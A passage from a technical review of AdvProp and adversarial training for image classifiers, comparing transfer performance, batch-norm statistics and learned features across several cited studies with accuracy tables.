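The improved recipe made the network more sensitive to both shape and texture, yet its shape bias barely changed. Training on stylised images raised sensitivity to shape and lowered sensitivity to texture, and the shape bias rose sharply. The cue-conflict test therefore did not detect the first network's richer features, and it scored the second network higher even though that network had become less sensitive to texture. None of the three networks had adversarial training. Testing an AdvProp network and its vanilla counterpart on the same benchmark would show which of the two patterns AdvProp follows.

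### Transfer to new tasks

Richer features should be useful for tasks that the network never trained on. Researchers test this either by freezing the network and training only a simple classifier on its output (frozen features), or by training all of its weights further on the new task (full fine-tuning). Frozen features are the more direct test, because fine-tuning can create features that the original network lacked.

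In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues applied both tests to ordinary adversarially trained networks on 12 sets of images. Despite these networks' lower ImageNet accuracy, their frozen features did better than those of standard networks on all 12 sets, by an average of 5.2 points. With full fine-tuning, the average lead was 0.8 points.

Much of the first lead comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the gains were 14 and 21 points. Without them, the average gain falls to 2.7 points. CIFAR's tiny images look blurry once enlarged for an ImageNet network, and a network that relies less on fine detail should cope better with them. Salman and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The best attack strength for CIFAR was about ten times the best strength for the other sets. When they shrank the images in every set to 32 pixels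 and enlarged them again, attack strength affected results on all the sets in much the same way.

Salman and colleagues also trained six architectures at one fixed attack strength. Among these, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in transfer to CIFAR-10. They conclude that accuracy and robustness help transfer separately. On that view, AdvProp's higher accuracy might help transfer, but its training on adversarial images may not add the benefit of robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues' network is not robust in clean mode, where it classified just 0.01% of images correctly under a 40-step attack with $\epsilon = 4$.

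Rebuffi and colleagues tested transfer from that network on five tasks, again using ViT-B/16. RESISC-45 contains aerial and satellite images, and DMLab contains computer-generated 3D scenes. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the jointly trained network starting in clean mode.

| Task | Vanilla, frozen | Adversarial only, frozen | Both, frozen | Vanilla, fine-tuned | Both, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
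| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 91.0 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 73.8 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 72.7 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 77.7 |
| RESISC-45 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| DMLab | 50.0 | 50.1 | 49.2 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| Average | 78.8 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 88.3 |

Joint training improves the frozen features on CIFAR and everyday scenes but makes them slightly worse on the two tasks least like ImageNet, for an average gain of 0.5 points. Full fine-tuning gives a more consistent gain of 0.9 points, or 1.1 if the network starts in robust mode. These gains are modest evidence that joint training produces richer features, but one might expect about the same gains from any network whose ImageNet accuracy is 1.1 points higher.

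In the adversarial-only column, frozen features are on average five points worse than vanilla ones, which conflicts with Salman and colleagues' findings. The two teams used different networks and attacks. Salman and colleagues picked the best attack strength for each task, while Rebuffi and colleagues used one strength for all tasks. Their vanilla transformer already reached 96% on CIFAR-10 with frozen features, compared with 81% for the vanilla network in the earlier study, which left little room for improvement. So adversarial training can produce more transferable features, but not reliably.

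AdvProp's own networks showed no overall advantage in a test of object detection, which requires a network to locate and name every object in a photograph. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), three of whom also wrote the AdvProp paper, built detectors from EfficientNets with vanilla, AdvProp and Noisy Student training. They then fine-tuned the detectors for up to 300 epochs on COCO, a standard detection dataset. The AdvProp detectors did about as well as the vanilla ones and sometimes worse, on both clean images and images with the 15 standard corruptions.

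Noisy Student also lost its advantage, so the result isn't specific to AdvProp. Long fine-tuning may erase the differences between the starting networks. However, Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNet-50s made better starting points for detection, including on COCO, though they used a different detector and the default training settings.

Chen and colleagues regained the benefit by using adversarial images during fine-tuning. For each image, their method creates one attack on how the model classifies objects and another on how it locates them, then trains on whichever raises the total loss more. On COCO's 100-point accuracy scale, this added 0.3 to 1.1 points on clean images and 0.8 to 3.8 on corrupted ones. In these experiments, the benefit came from training on adversarial images for the final task, not from features carried over from ImageNet.

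Djolonga and colleagues compared networks, including some AdvProp ones, and found that robustness scores added little to ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of transfer. They split the new tasks into natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and "structured" tasks that depend on the layout of a scene. No robustness score predicted success well on specialised or structured tasks. ImageNet accuracy was the best predictor for structured tasks.

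### The gap between main and auxiliary layers

An AdvProp network can process a clean image through either set of batch-norm layers, because the two paths share everything else. Xie and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation images both ways, using networks trained at $\epsilon = 4$. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many more errors the network makes through the auxiliary layers.

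| Network | Main layers | Auxiliary layers | Gap, points | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.1% | 73.7% | 3.4 | 15% |
| B3 | 81.8% | 78.6% | 3.2 | 18% |
| B5 | 84.3% | 82.1% | 2.2 | 14% |
| B7 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 1.9 | 13% |

Xie and colleagues use the gap to measure how much the distributions of clean and adversarial images differ. Because it shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.9, they infer that large networks represent the two kinds of image much more similarly. But B7 also makes far fewer errors than B0. As a share of errors, the gap first grows and then ends only slightly below where it started, which is much weaker evidence that the representations converge.

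The gap also combines the effect of separate means and variances with that of separate scales and shifts. When B3 uses its auxiliary layers, it scores 78.6%, close to the 78.2% of a B3 trained only on adversarial images, so it may simply be acting as a network trained to classify adversarial images.

Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects at test time in their CIFAR-10 network. They kept the scales and shifts for adversarial images but recalculated the means and variances from clean images. Accuracy under a PGD attack with $\epsilon = 8$ was 51.8%, compared with 51.3% when the means and variances came from adversarial images. When they used the scales and shifts for clean images instead, accuracy under attack was zero with either set of means and variances.

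In another experiment, each kind of image was normalised with the other kind's statistics throughout training. At $\epsilon = 16$, accuracy under attack was 31.3%, against 31.7% with the usual arrangement. If the difference between the two distributions were the main problem, swapping the statistics should have reduced accuracy substantially.

Separate statistics still have some effect. With shared scales and shifts, giving each kind of image its own means and variances raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.0% to 43.0% at $\epsilon = 8$, close to the 46.2% that Zhang and colleagues got by separating everything. At $\epsilon = 16$, it reached only 10.6%, compared with 23.1% when everything was separated, so the original explanation is incomplete.

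*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) defends the explanation that Xie and Yuille first proposed. It compares batch-norm statistics in two ResNet-26 networks, one trained on clean ImageNet images and the other on adversarial ones, and finds clear differences. However, the two networks have different weights, so their statistics could differ even on identical images. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is the better test because it changes the images and keeps the weights fixed.

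These results show how much one set of shared weights can do, though not directly whether the features are richer. Swapping the one duplicated vector in Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer switches its accuracy on ImageNet-A between 38.4% and 13.4%. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result by sharing everything except the final classifier. One classifier reached 91.4% accuracy on clean images, and the other reached 28.8% under attack. The shared features therefore contain enough information for both tasks, which is a kind of richness, although the clean classifier was almost three points less accurate than a network with two sets of batch-norm layers.

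### Looking inside the networks

Ordinary adversarial training makes features simpler and, by most of the measures here, poorer. *The shape and simplicity biases* paper reports that many neurons in adversarially trained networks respond to smoother patterns and to fewer types of image. In AlexNet, the first-layer filters become smoother and less varied, and many colourful edge detectors turn black and white. When noise was added to an image, these filters blocked most of it. The average roughness of the filters fell by about 40% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but rose slightly in ResNet-50, so smoother filters can't be the whole explanation.

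Some of the lost detail is useful. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered images to leave only high-frequency detail and found that adversarially trained networks could recognise almost none of them. Across their 48 networks, those with some ability to use this detail tended to be more accurate on most of the other tests. The link weakened once a network had a little of this ability, and even the best network recognised only 9% of the filtered images on average.

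In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods that use a network's outputs and features to detect images belonging to none of its classes. They applied these methods to 56 ResNet-50s, including many trained against PGD attacks. Adversarial training narrowed the margins between class scores, and those networks were generally worse than the vanilla one at detecting unfamiliar images. But detection also got slightly worse among networks more accurate than the vanilla one. Strong augmentation such as CutMix raised accuracy while compressing the features. The decline depended on the detection method, but it shows that higher accuracy need not come from a richer set of features.

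A geometric comparison by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, considers every possible image that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They start from random noise, adjust it until the network is confident, and repeat this to collect a sample. They then measure in how many directions the sample varies:

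$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. Three directions with a variance of 4 each give $d = 144/48 = 3$. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give $d = 144/102$, or about 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a dimension of about 10. The images a vanilla network confidently assigns to that class have a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, those more resistant to attack had lower dimensions, though even the best remained far above real photographs. So robust networks confidently assign a narrower range of images to each class, which is a real difference in what they represent. This isn't evidence of richer features, and it probably has little bearing on AdvProp, because the jointly trained transformer has almost no resistance to strong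 attacks in clean mode.

Rebuffi and colleagues examined the filters of that kind of network. They trained versions of the transformer with different weights on the clean and adversarial losses, then plotted the main patterns in the first layer. Training on clean images alone produced mostly colour patterns, and training on adversarial images alone produced mostly black-and-white ones. When the clean loss had 40% or 60% of the weight, close to AdvProp's equal split, the filters included circles and stars that appeared in neither of the other networks. They call this a "new hybrid representation". It is the most direct evidence that joint training creates features that neither kind of image produces alone. But they judged the filters by eye, in one layer of one architecture, and did not test whether the new patterns cause the higher accuracy.
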